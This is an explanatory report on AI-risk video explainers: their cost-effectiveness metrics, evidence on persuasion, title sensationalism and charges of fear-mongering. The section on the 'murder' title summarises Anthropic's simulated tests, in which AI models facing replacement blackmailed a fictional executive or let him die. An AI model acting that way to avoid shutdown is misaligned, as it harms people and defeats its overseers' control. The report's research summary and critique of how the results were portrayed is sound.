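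Abramovitch found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, he calculated that paying people the world's average wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar, and promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about eight.

A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which is 60 million minutes of viewing, or roughly eight minutes per dollar. Abramovitch tripled that figure to 24 because Americans are richer and more influential than the average person. On his figures, a dollar spent on a good channel buys six to 12 times as much adjusted attention as a dollar spent on a Super Bowl ad.

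He was inconsistent about the audience. In the discussion that followed, he suggested that an American might count for seven times the world average, based on income, which would raise the advertisement to about 52. But he had given it a fidelity of 1, and 30 seconds is very little time to explain why an AI system might resist its makers. With a fidelity of 0.5, the advertisement would be back at 26. The comparison also favours television by leaving out the cost of making the advertisement.

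The bigger weakness is that the channels' scores depend heavily on the weights. By Abramovitch's original figures, Miles's channel produced 32 unweighted minutes per dollar, only four times as many as YouTube promotion. The rest of his lead came from the audience weight of 12. Abramovitch based that weight on his informal poll of about 50 people, three of whom said they worked in the field because of Miles. He met most of the respondents at Mox or at a local social evening, which he admitted made people close to AI safety more likely to appear in his sample.

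### Trazzi's objections

Trazzi's TikTok clips originally scored 18. He objected that Abramovitch had counted only about a tenth of the minutes and had used a cost of $24,000 instead of the $8,000 his grant had covered so far. With both corrections, he calculated a score of 389, which would have put him above the range for good channels.

Abramovitch answered that the cost should be even higher, at $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting clips for 13 weeks and valued his time at $2,000 a week. He argued that if creators could leave out unpaid weeks, they could improve their scores by not paying themselves. Trazzi let him use the higher cost and gave a total of 4.15 million minutes, which makes 160 minutes per dollar.

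The error in the minutes began with a misunderstanding, when Abramovitch asked for viewer-minutes and Trazzi sent views. Abramovitch multiplied the views by the length of an average clip, but Trazzi's longer clips, some of them over two minutes, accounted for most of the viewing.

Trazzi described 18 and 389 as quality-adjusted scores, but they look like plain minutes per dollar. At a cost of $24,000, 18 minutes per dollar comes to 432,000 minutes, about a tenth of the total he later counted, which fits his complaint. The corrected quality-adjusted score is 16 with the quality weight of 0.1 that Abramovitch gave the clips, or 160 with the weight of 1.0 that Trazzi proposed.

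The two men never agreed on the weights. Abramovitch thought that clips from other people's interviews conveyed a message poorly and that short videos reached a weaker audience. Trazzi pointed out that 88% of his TikTok viewers were over 25 and more than half lived in rich countries. He also thought it odd that his YouTube channel had a weight of 0.2 and Miles's had 12, when his own second most popular video was an interview with Miles, and he proposed raising his to 2.7. Nanda agreed that 0.2 was too low but doubted that anyone scrolling through TikTok absorbed much, and Trazzi halved his own estimate of the clips' fidelity. Abramovitch had published the spreadsheet so that people could enter their own weights, and Chen expected them to disagree.

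Other readers questioned the use of minutes. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour, although the second option produces more viewer-minutes. Michael Dickens agreed that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first, and ranked the channels again. In the last column of this table, which combines views and minutes, an average channel would score about 1:

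| Channel | Views per dollar | Views and minutes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| Rob Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

AI in Context and Species do well by either method. But Dickens made the table before Trazzi and Miles had corrected their figures. Trazzi's corrected viewing minutes would roughly triple his combined score and move his clips into first place. Abramovitch's claim that short videos are less cost-effective than ordinary YouTube videos depends on the quality weights, not the viewing data.

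Spartz defended longer videos by saying that advertisers pay ten to a hundred times less per view for short ones, because their makers can rarely persuade viewers to buy something or join a group. But his own earnings give Kaufman some support. The 40-minute video earned less than twice as much per view as the 10-minute one, despite being four times as long.

Liron Shapira complained that the method penalizes young shows, which spend money now to build an audience later. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would claim it. His rule is fairer for judging past work than for deciding whom to fund next. Another reader, Jamie Harris, pointed out that a funder would also need to count the channels that failed.

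A commenter called lilly raised the most important objection for the rest of this question. She compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, when donors want to know how many people avoid malaria.

### The price of an hour and its value

AI in Context has published the clearest figures on the cost of reaching an audience. The team reports spending 11 cents per watch hour on its first video and 39 cents on its second, including staff time, though its totals for the second, $174,000 and 419,000 hours, work out to nearly 42 cents. In Abramovitch's terms, the first video produced 525 minutes of viewing per dollar and the second 144, before any weighting for quality. Doom Debates earns two cents per watch hour from YouTube ads, about a fifth of what the first video cost per hour.

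The charity's other work looks far more expensive per hour than its videos. A reader of 80,000 Hours' review divided the charity's total spending by the hours people spent with its content, and got $14.90 per hour in 2022 and $18 in 2024. That spending includes career advice and other services, so the comparison exaggerates how much cheaper the videos are.

The team thinks an hour of video could also be worth only a third to a three-hundredth as much as an hour of reading on the charity's website, because viewers are more passive and less likely to be the people it wants to advise. At the lowest estimate, the equivalent of one hour of reading would cost about $34 through the first video and $125 through the second. The team considers even these prices to be in the cheaper part of the range for programmes that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile. But its guesses about value differ by a factor of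 100, so the price per hour is a poor guide to what the charity got for its money.

The team admits that, although it tracks views and hours, it has no good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what viewers do. When a reader asked what the videos were supposed to achieve, the team replied that it had no final measure yet and that this was its biggest open question. For the third video, it made the suggested next steps clearer and built a new page to help viewers choose among them, according to 80,000 Hours. That could eventually show how many people do something after watching.

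### Whether videos change opinions

An explainer's work can change how people answer a survey immediately afterward. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about threats to humanity, surveyed ten groups of 50 people before and after showing them articles and videos about AI. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* reports that, on average, 40% of participants became more aware of the danger, with results from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

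Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, found a similar change in workshops about AI. At the start, about 10% of participants thought the AI revolution was as important as the evolution of humans, and by the end about 40% did. Both results come from people who made or promoted the material, and participants who answer the same question twice in one sitting may guess how their answers are expected to change.

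People who already know the subject change their views less than newcomers do. At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, 89 people answered questions about AI risk before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that newcomers came to see the risk as higher, while the views of self-described experts did not change much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts who were given articles about safety became slightly more concerned, but the increase could not be distinguished from chance. Explainers may therefore have more effect on people who have never heard the argument than on those who have heard it and disagree.

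It is much less clear how long any change lasts. The Existential Risk Observatory's first study didn't test this, and relied on earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. The Observatory's founder, Otto, later said that an average of 22% of participants still had a changed view of whether AI threatened human existence. He multiplied this rate by the estimated readership of the group's articles to get 1.8 million converts. That assumes people who come across an article in a newspaper respond like paid participants asked to read it, and Otto conceded that his readership figures might be too high.

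Experiments on persuasion by conversation suggest a faster decline. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), skilled human persuaders moved people's attitudes by 7.3 percentage points in a written conversation. After a median of ten months, only 0.4 points remained, too little to distinguish from zero. AI persuaders moved attitudes by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. If the 6.8-point rise in people's extinction estimates faded at the same rates, between 0.4 and 1 point would be left.

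Viewers can come back for more after one video. Trazzi argues that people need to encounter the idea several times. He learned about *AI 2027* from a podcast, then the text, then two videos, and understood more each time. Matt Brooks, commenting on Abramovitch's comparison, thought that watching even a one-minute video would lead a platform to recommend more videos on the subject, and that much of the value might come from those recommendations.

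Two sets of experiments give reasons for doubt. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant slipped arguments about a universal basic income into people's everyday chats. Eight weeks of this had little effect, while one open conversation on the subject moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In *Short term exposure filter bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization*, nearly 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube with altered recommendations. The changes had limited effects on their opinions, though the researchers couldn't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups.

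Neither experiment tested fans who choose to follow someone like Miles for years, and those fans may well change more. But the results make it risky to assume that a large effect right after a video will last, or that many brief exposures will add up.

There is little sign that explainers have persuaded the public to put extinction first. People in the Seismic Foundation's research ranked it below their other worries about AI, though the Philadelphia Inquirer gives no date for the research, which may predate the most popular videos. Surveys show that most Americans support government rules for AI, but people can want rules for reasons other than extinction, such as fear for their jobs or their children. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, worries that the money behind the opposing camps has polarised policymakers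 and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

### Emails and protests

Actions are easier to count than opinions. In May 2025 Siliconversations released a video with ControlAI about how viewers could contact their political representatives in 17 seconds with the group's online tool. When the video had about 80,000 views, viewers had sent more than 2,000 emails, a rate of at least 2.5% per view. Rational Animations' film with ControlAI had about 18 times as many views but led to far fewer emails, according to Trazzi, who had spoken to people on both sides. Its rate must have been well under 0.15%.

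Trazzi attributes the difference to Siliconversations repeatedly asking viewers to send emails. He argued that the email was the whole point of that video, whereas a video about AI risk in general might only have a link in the comments. The audience may also matter, because regular viewers probably saw the Siliconversations video first, and they are more likely to do what a creator they trust asks. One person can also send several emails.

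For a group that wants political pressure, Siliconversations' 80,000 views were more useful than the film's 1.4 million. A creator with a modest but loyal following can therefore be valuable in a way that a ranking by viewer-minutes would not show. It is still unclear whether the 2,000 emails changed any legislator's mind.

Short videos produce smaller commitments. One of Trazzi's TikTok clips got 1.4 million views and brought him 11,000 followers, about 0.8% of views. He reported about 1.2 million views on YouTube in an update for late August and early September 2025 (Trazzi, in *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*). Later, as a Frame fellow, he organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which The New York Times and The Atlantic covered. But the crowd included Scott Alexander, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, who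 already knew about AI risk. Without a count of how the others heard about the protest, nobody can say how much his audience contributed.

### Routes into AI safety work

A video that changes nothing for most of its viewers can still matter if it leads a few of them to careers working on AI risk. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Miles for this, and three people told Abramovitch they owed their jobs to Miles, which is direct but anecdotal evidence that it worked. If they were the only three, $300,000 in grants would come to $100,000 per career. There were almost certainly more, because Abramovitch spoke to only about 50 people. But some would have found the field without Miles, which raises the cost per additional researcher.

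Trazzi has also met people at safety organisations and training programmes who discovered AI risk through his podcast. Such stories leave out everyone who watched but didn't enter the field, and people tend to remember one video as a turning point even when several things influenced them. Abramovitch thought people often need one to three years of contact with a movement's ideas before they change careers.

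In the 2020 survey of the effective altruism movement, which many people in AI safety belong to, only 17 respondents said they had first heard of the movement from a YouTube channel. Nine of them named Science4All or Monsieur Phi, two French channels that cover AI risk alongside other subjects. The survey covers the wider movement and long predates the popular videos of 2025, so it can't measure their effect. Still, the two French educators, whose income didn't depend on AI risk, brought in more of these respondents than all the other channels named combined.

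Small audiences can also include people who already have influence. In *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, De Santis (2026) says the charity's long interviews reach tens of thousands of people, including listeners in government and at leading AI companies who say they find the interviews useful. A podcaster with that audience might influence policy more than a TikTok creator with a million views, even though almost all of the podcaster's public numbers would be lower.

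Creators who want to use this evidence to win a grant have to collect it, for example by asking new researchers how they found the field or by giving each video its own sign-up link. They can then show a funder something better than views. AI in Context has the staff to do this, but someone making videos alone would have to take the time from scripting and editing. Most funders also still ask for views first.

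## The pressure to sensationalize

Creators who need views, whether to attract advertisers or to support a grant application, have a reason to choose the most frightening accurate title, and sometimes one that exaggerates. Critics blame this incentive for much of the alarm about AI, while many creators reply that the alarm is justified. Both could be right, since people can exaggerate a real danger.

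### From a title to an income

People browsing YouTube's home page usually haven't decided what to watch, so a title and thumbnail have to catch their interest. YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs* states that half of all channels and videos have a click-through rate between 2% and 10%. If YouTube shows a video a million times, a rate of 4% brings 40,000 views and a rate of 6% brings 60,000. At the $4 to $7 per thousand views that Drew Spartz reported, the extra 20,000 views are worth only $80 to $140.

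The larger reward comes if YouTube then recommends the video to more people. YouTube tells creators that its system considers whether viewers click, how long they watch and whether they respond well. In *On YouTube’s recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering there, said recommendations drove more viewing than subscriptions or search. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* suggests that even creators with large followings have to win most of their clicks again with each video.

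More views bring in more advertising money, and the creator can cite them in a grant application. Several newer funders, including the organisers of the Berkeley residency, judge their spending partly by views. A title that attracts many more viewers can therefore help pay for the next year's work.

YouTube has tried to make misleading titles less profitable. It optimised for clicks and views in 2011 but now aims for long-term satisfaction, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*. YouTube warns creators that people soon leave clickbait videos, which it then recommends less. In 2019 it also began recommending less "borderline" content, and says that Americans watched 70% less of it through recommendations that year. There is no sign that YouTube treats warnings about AI as borderline.

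These measures work best against a title that exaggerates more than the video does. If the narrator exaggerates just as much, viewers may believe all of it and watch to the end.

### How creators test titles

A creator can upload up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two for one video. YouTube shows them to different viewers at the same time for up to two weeks, then keeps the version that produces the most watch time. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that the company chose watch time over clicks so that titles would help people avoid videos they don't want. *YouTube creators can now test multiple video titles* (Weatherbed, 2025) reported in December that YouTube had extended the tests from thumbnails to titles for everyone with access to its advanced features.

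Suppose YouTube tests two titles for a video by showing each one 20,000 times. The more lurid title gets 1,000 clicks, but those viewers leave after an average of four minutes, for a total of 4,000 minutes of viewing. The plainer one gets 800 clicks from people who stay for an average of six minutes, for a total of 4,800. The plainer title wins because the test compares viewing time rather than clicks.

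But the creator chooses which titles to test, so if all three are frightening, the winner will be too. Watch time also doesn't show whether viewers came away believing something true.

### The "murder" title

At the Frame Fellowship's event in Berkeley, Spartz described a video he had made about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said the video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in the research paper, after which it reached 10 million views.

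He didn't say how many views the video had before the change, or mention testing the titles at the same time. YouTube advises creators not to judge titles by trying them one after another, because each may reach a different audience. The new word may well have rescued the video, but nobody can tell how many of the 10 million views came from it.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests of 16 AI models from several developers in simulated workplaces. When faced with replacement and given the chance to blackmail a fictional executive, most models did. In a more extreme test, seven of the ten models for which Anthropic published results let the executive die more than half the time.

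Anthropic called this last scenario "extremely contrived". The researchers had written the scenarios so that harm seemed the only way for a model to reach its goals, and adjusted the blackmail prompts to make misconduct by two Claude models more likely. When they removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

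"Murder" is a reasonable word for what the models chose to do in the simulation. The researchers later used it themselves in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). So did a writer for Lawfare, who also explained that the workplaces were simulated. Fox 5 New York ran an equally alarming headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, but said in its first sentence that these were controlled experiments.

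A title needs more care than an article because most people read only the title. At a click-through rate of 4%, 24 of every 25 people who see the word "murder" in a title never reach the explanation, and some will conclude that an AI tried to kill a real person.

People who clicked may have got a better account, but it still had serious errors. Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) reproduces the narration of a video that is probably Spartz's. It doesn't name his channel, but the subject matches, and a public list of the video's sources gives an earlier title about blackmail. The narrator says an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee", then explains that researchers had set up a scenario. His main figures match Anthropic's, but he says the prompts were "totally neutral" and the researchers hadn't biased the models in any way. He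 leaves out the warning that the lethal scenario was contrived, so viewers could easily think the models had harmless alternatives and chose to kill anyway.

The earlier title was inaccurate too. As *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown* records, it called the victim a researcher, when the models had blackmailed a fictional executive. "In a simulation, most AIs let a man die" would have been frightening and far more accurate than either title, though it might have drawn fewer viewers.

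Spartz has since turned to stories of AI takeover, which he said evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Such stories are also harder to check, because there is no experiment to compare them with. His title *What You Would See During an AI Takeover* at least makes clear that the events are hypothetical. The narrator of the "murder" video is less careful when he refers viewers to a takeover scenario he calls "evidence-based", since even a well-researched scenario is a forecast.

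### Do frightening words win?

The best experimental evidence comes from written headlines. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed more than 12,000 experiments by Upworthy, a news site known for clickbait. From 2013 to 2015, the site had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same story and counted their clicks. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1%.

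The effect is small. It would raise a title's click rate from 4% to about 4.09%, which is 920 more views for every million times it is shown. It can't explain Spartz's hit, since he replaced one negative word with another.

In Upworthy's headlines, words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, though Robertson and colleagues had expected them to increase clicks. Sad words slightly increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more to what people share in public than to what they read in private. Headlines also got fewer clicks later in Upworthy's life, perhaps because readers had grown used to its style. Explainers who promise catastrophe every week could lose clicks for the same reason.

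*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) examined six million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no clear difference in shares. The Upworthy results are better evidence about titles because they compare headlines for the same story, whereas this study compared different stories. People may also click on grim news without wanting to "like" it.

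Neither study covers YouTube, where a thumbnail appears beside the title and a small lead in clicks can grow through recommendations. AI in Context has tested titles there and found that attention-grabbing phrases such as "dark reign" didn't necessarily do better. Its second video had a higher click-through rate than its first but got less than a third as many views. The average viewer also watched more of the second video, 35% compared with 29%. The team suspects people shared it less. Traffic from sites outside YouTube fell from 4% of the total for the first video to 1.1% for the second.

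YouTube says a video that does well on both measures can also stop spreading because its topic is narrow and the system runs out of interested people. This may push explainers towards familiar subjects, such as crime, and away from technical terms. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, told the Berkeley audience that the public has no idea what a "mesa-optimizer" is. "Murder" may have helped Spartz because everyone understands it, which would be a reason to use plain words rather than frightening ones.

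### Audience capture

A creator can also exaggerate gradually by giving an existing audience more of what it likes. This is called audience capture, and it doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose an explainer makes five accurate videos, sees that the most alarming one did best, and makes five more like it. Each new video may still be accurate, but together they make the danger look more certain than the explainer thinks it is.

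YouTube encourages creators to ask, "Does my audience like this?" It says one failed experiment won't necessarily hurt a channel, because the system judges each video on fresh data, but frequently posting videos people don't enjoy can reduce the channel's reach over time. An explainer who comes to think AI is less dangerous could probably say so once without much loss, but making that the channel's new theme would be much riskier.

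Paying readers can have the same effect. A newsletter writer with 500 subscribers at $10 a month would lose $12,000 a year, before fees, if a fifth of them left over a change of position. Because it is easier to keep putting off the article that would annoy subscribers, the writer may never have to choose openly between money and honesty.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens to explainers of AI risk. Spartz's move towards takeover stories fits the pattern, but he may simply have found that stories teach people more. Researchers could find out by following creators for several years and comparing what they publish with what they say they believe.

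Sceptics also have audiences to please. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, called the warnings "sensationalist" in an essay for Zeteo's paying subscribers, but the essay's own headline was also dramatic. Zeteo had published an opposing essay by Nate Soares the day before, behind the same paywall, so it could sell subscriptions to people on both sides.

### What grants change

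Rob Miles thinks creators should look for money that doesn't depend on views, according to Podcasts Distilled's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). Patrons and grants had already freed him from relying on views for income.

A funder has to accept slow work in return. When Miles had made about seven videos in a year, three of them for Computerphile, a critic asked whether the Long-Term Future Fund could find someone equally good who would make many more. An EA Funds employee doubted it. He expected most YouTubers to distort or oversimplify important ideas, and worried that their videos might do more harm than good.

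A patient grantmaker can remove much of the pressure to write lurid titles, but may add pressure to reach a particular conclusion. In Abramovitch's formula, a video scores lower if its message differs from the funder's views, however accurate it is. The Future of Life Institute lists preferred topics, and an advocacy group that supplies the script leaves even less room for disagreement. An explainer who decided that extinction was very unlikely might keep most of their advertising income but would probably struggle to renew a grant for warning people about it.

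Funders who ask for views per dollar put creators under pressure to attract views as well as to please the funder. They could reduce both pressures by asking outside experts, including one who disagrees with them, to check a sample of a creator's videos before renewing a grant. A creator with several kinds of income can also risk displeasing one source, as Miles could because he had both patrons and grants.

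### Charges of fear-mongering

The journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, called apocalyptic claims "based on literally nothing" and a proven way for the AI industry to build hype and influence regulation. She also accused people who make them of terrorising the public. After she shared a sceptical thread about the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, many anxious readers messaged her. Their messages show that the warnings upset people, which doesn't make the warnings wrong.

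In 2023 the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt made a more specific accusation against *The AI Dilemma*, a video talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. In her Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, she called the talk "Panic-as-a-Business". The speakers had said that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. But only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents answered the question about losing control of AI, and 81 of them put the chance at 10% or more. Only 17% of those invited took the survey.

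Weiss-Blatt was right about the number of people but went too far in calling the whole claim false. Half of 162 is 81, but if those 162 were chosen at random from the 738 participants, the share is a fair estimate for all of them. The low response rate is a bigger problem, since worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. A later survey of 1,580 researchers found a similar share.

Harris exaggerated more clearly when promoting the talk, writing that half of them saw a 10% chance that "EVERYONE DIES". The survey question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and people could survive disempowerment.

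AI in Context's video about *AI 2027* drew complaints about what it left out. One reader of the team's review wanted viewers to know that the scenario depends heavily on its authors' guesses, and that critics think their model would produce early dates almost regardless of the data. The forecast also extends a graph of the length of tasks AI can complete, and Gary Marcus and others have disputed the graph's methods. The reader thought the video wrongly implied that most experts agreed, and cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that existing approaches would scale up to human-level AI. Opinions may have changed since the survey, but viewers still needed to know how *AI 2027* reached its forecast.

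Some viewers also called the channel's first two videos alarmist, although 97% of the ratings on the first were positive. The reader's complaint may be valid despite the high ratings, because people can enjoy a video without knowing what it leaves out. *AI 2027* held viewers' attention because it was a story, and a story is harder to interrupt with caveats than a lecture.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

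On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and arson, alleging that he then tried to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). He pleaded not guilty.

A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said they had helped incite the attack, which he called the logical outcome of the book's message.

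Altman was more measured, writing that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asking people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* condemned the violence and asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place.

The post about the book doesn't prove that the book caused the attack, and the accused has not been convicted. Not all the anger comes from talk of extinction. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, leaving a note that read "no data centers". Axios saw no clear trend of AI-related violence in April, but *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reported that threats were rising by July.

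Explainers can't dismiss the charge completely. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may see violence as self-defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted one person who thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attacks, but who warned that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. Explainers therefore have a duty to reject violence plainly and to offer frightened viewers something lawful to do.

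In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz condemned political violence without qualification. He called it ineffective, said it would be immoral even if it worked, and told readers not to tolerate anyone who used it.

### Telling alarm from exaggeration

The best reply to the charge of fear-mongering is that a frightening claim may be true. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), an essay otherwise very critical of the movement, quotes Coxon as writing of his colleagues' fears, "This is not a marketing stunt." An explainer who sincerely expects a catastrophe would mislead people by sounding calm. Ladish told the Berkeley audience that strangers in bars and taxis became curious when he dropped the jargon and said, "I think we might all die." That statement is alarming, but "I think" and "might" also make it an honest account of his opinion.

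Understatement can mislead too. Hank Green's SciShow episode left the word "extinction" out of a statement about extinction. Tenbarge wrote that Coxon had reportedly spent only about six weeks, or at most a few months, at Anthropic. Duncan adds that Coxon had spent three years training large models at Anthropic and OpenAI. These accounts can both be true, but readers who saw only Tenbarge's would underrate Coxon's experience.

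A creator can check a title by imagining how someone who had read only the title would react to the full source. The title exaggerates if the source would make the danger seem much smaller to that person, and understates the danger if the source would make it seem greater. If the person would be just as worried, the title is alarming but fair. The same check works for sentences in a script and for reassuring claims.

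| Claim | What the source supports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tried to "murder" an employee | In a contrived simulation, most models tested let a fictional executive die | Exaggerates unless it mentions the simulation |
| The prompts were "totally neutral" | Researchers made harm seem the only way for models to reach their goals | Exaggerates |
| Half of researchers see a 10% chance that "EVERYONE DIES" | Half of those who answered gave at least 10% to extinction or permanent disempowerment | Fair about the share, exaggerates the outcome |
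| Experts signed a statement about AI risk, quoted without "extinction" | The statement names extinction | Understates |

The check doesn't work as well for forecasts, because no source can confirm what will happen. A creator can instead say who made the forecast, how they made it, and what a well-informed critic thinks is wrong with it. This takes two or three sentences and would have answered much of the complaint about the *AI 2027* video.

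### Checks before and after publication

AI in Context asks technical advisers to approve a video before it comes out. They can catch factual errors, but advisers who share the team's outlook may not notice a missing counterargument. A sceptical reviewer would be more likely to notice it, and reviewing a video for a one-person channel might take no more than a few hours.

The public source list for the "murder" video gives a timestamp and a link for each major claim, so viewers can check them quickly. But links alone aren't enough. For the claim that an AI "literally tried to murder" someone, the list cites a Newsweek article instead of the research. For the claim that the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail, it cites Anthropic, though Anthropic's own account describes prompts implying that only blackmail would work. Very few viewers will follow that link and discover the mistake.

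Some writers disclose personal interests as well. Platformer's column on the Altman attack begins by telling readers that the author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

Corrections are harder for video-makers than for writers, who can edit the text. Weiss-Blatt asked The New York Times and Time to correct opinion articles that had repeated the survey claim, but someone who works alone has no editor to contact. Videos also go out of date. The narrator of the "murder" video tells viewers that these are "the very same models that you use today", but according to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. A creator can change the title or add a note to the description, but most people who have already watched the video won't see either change.
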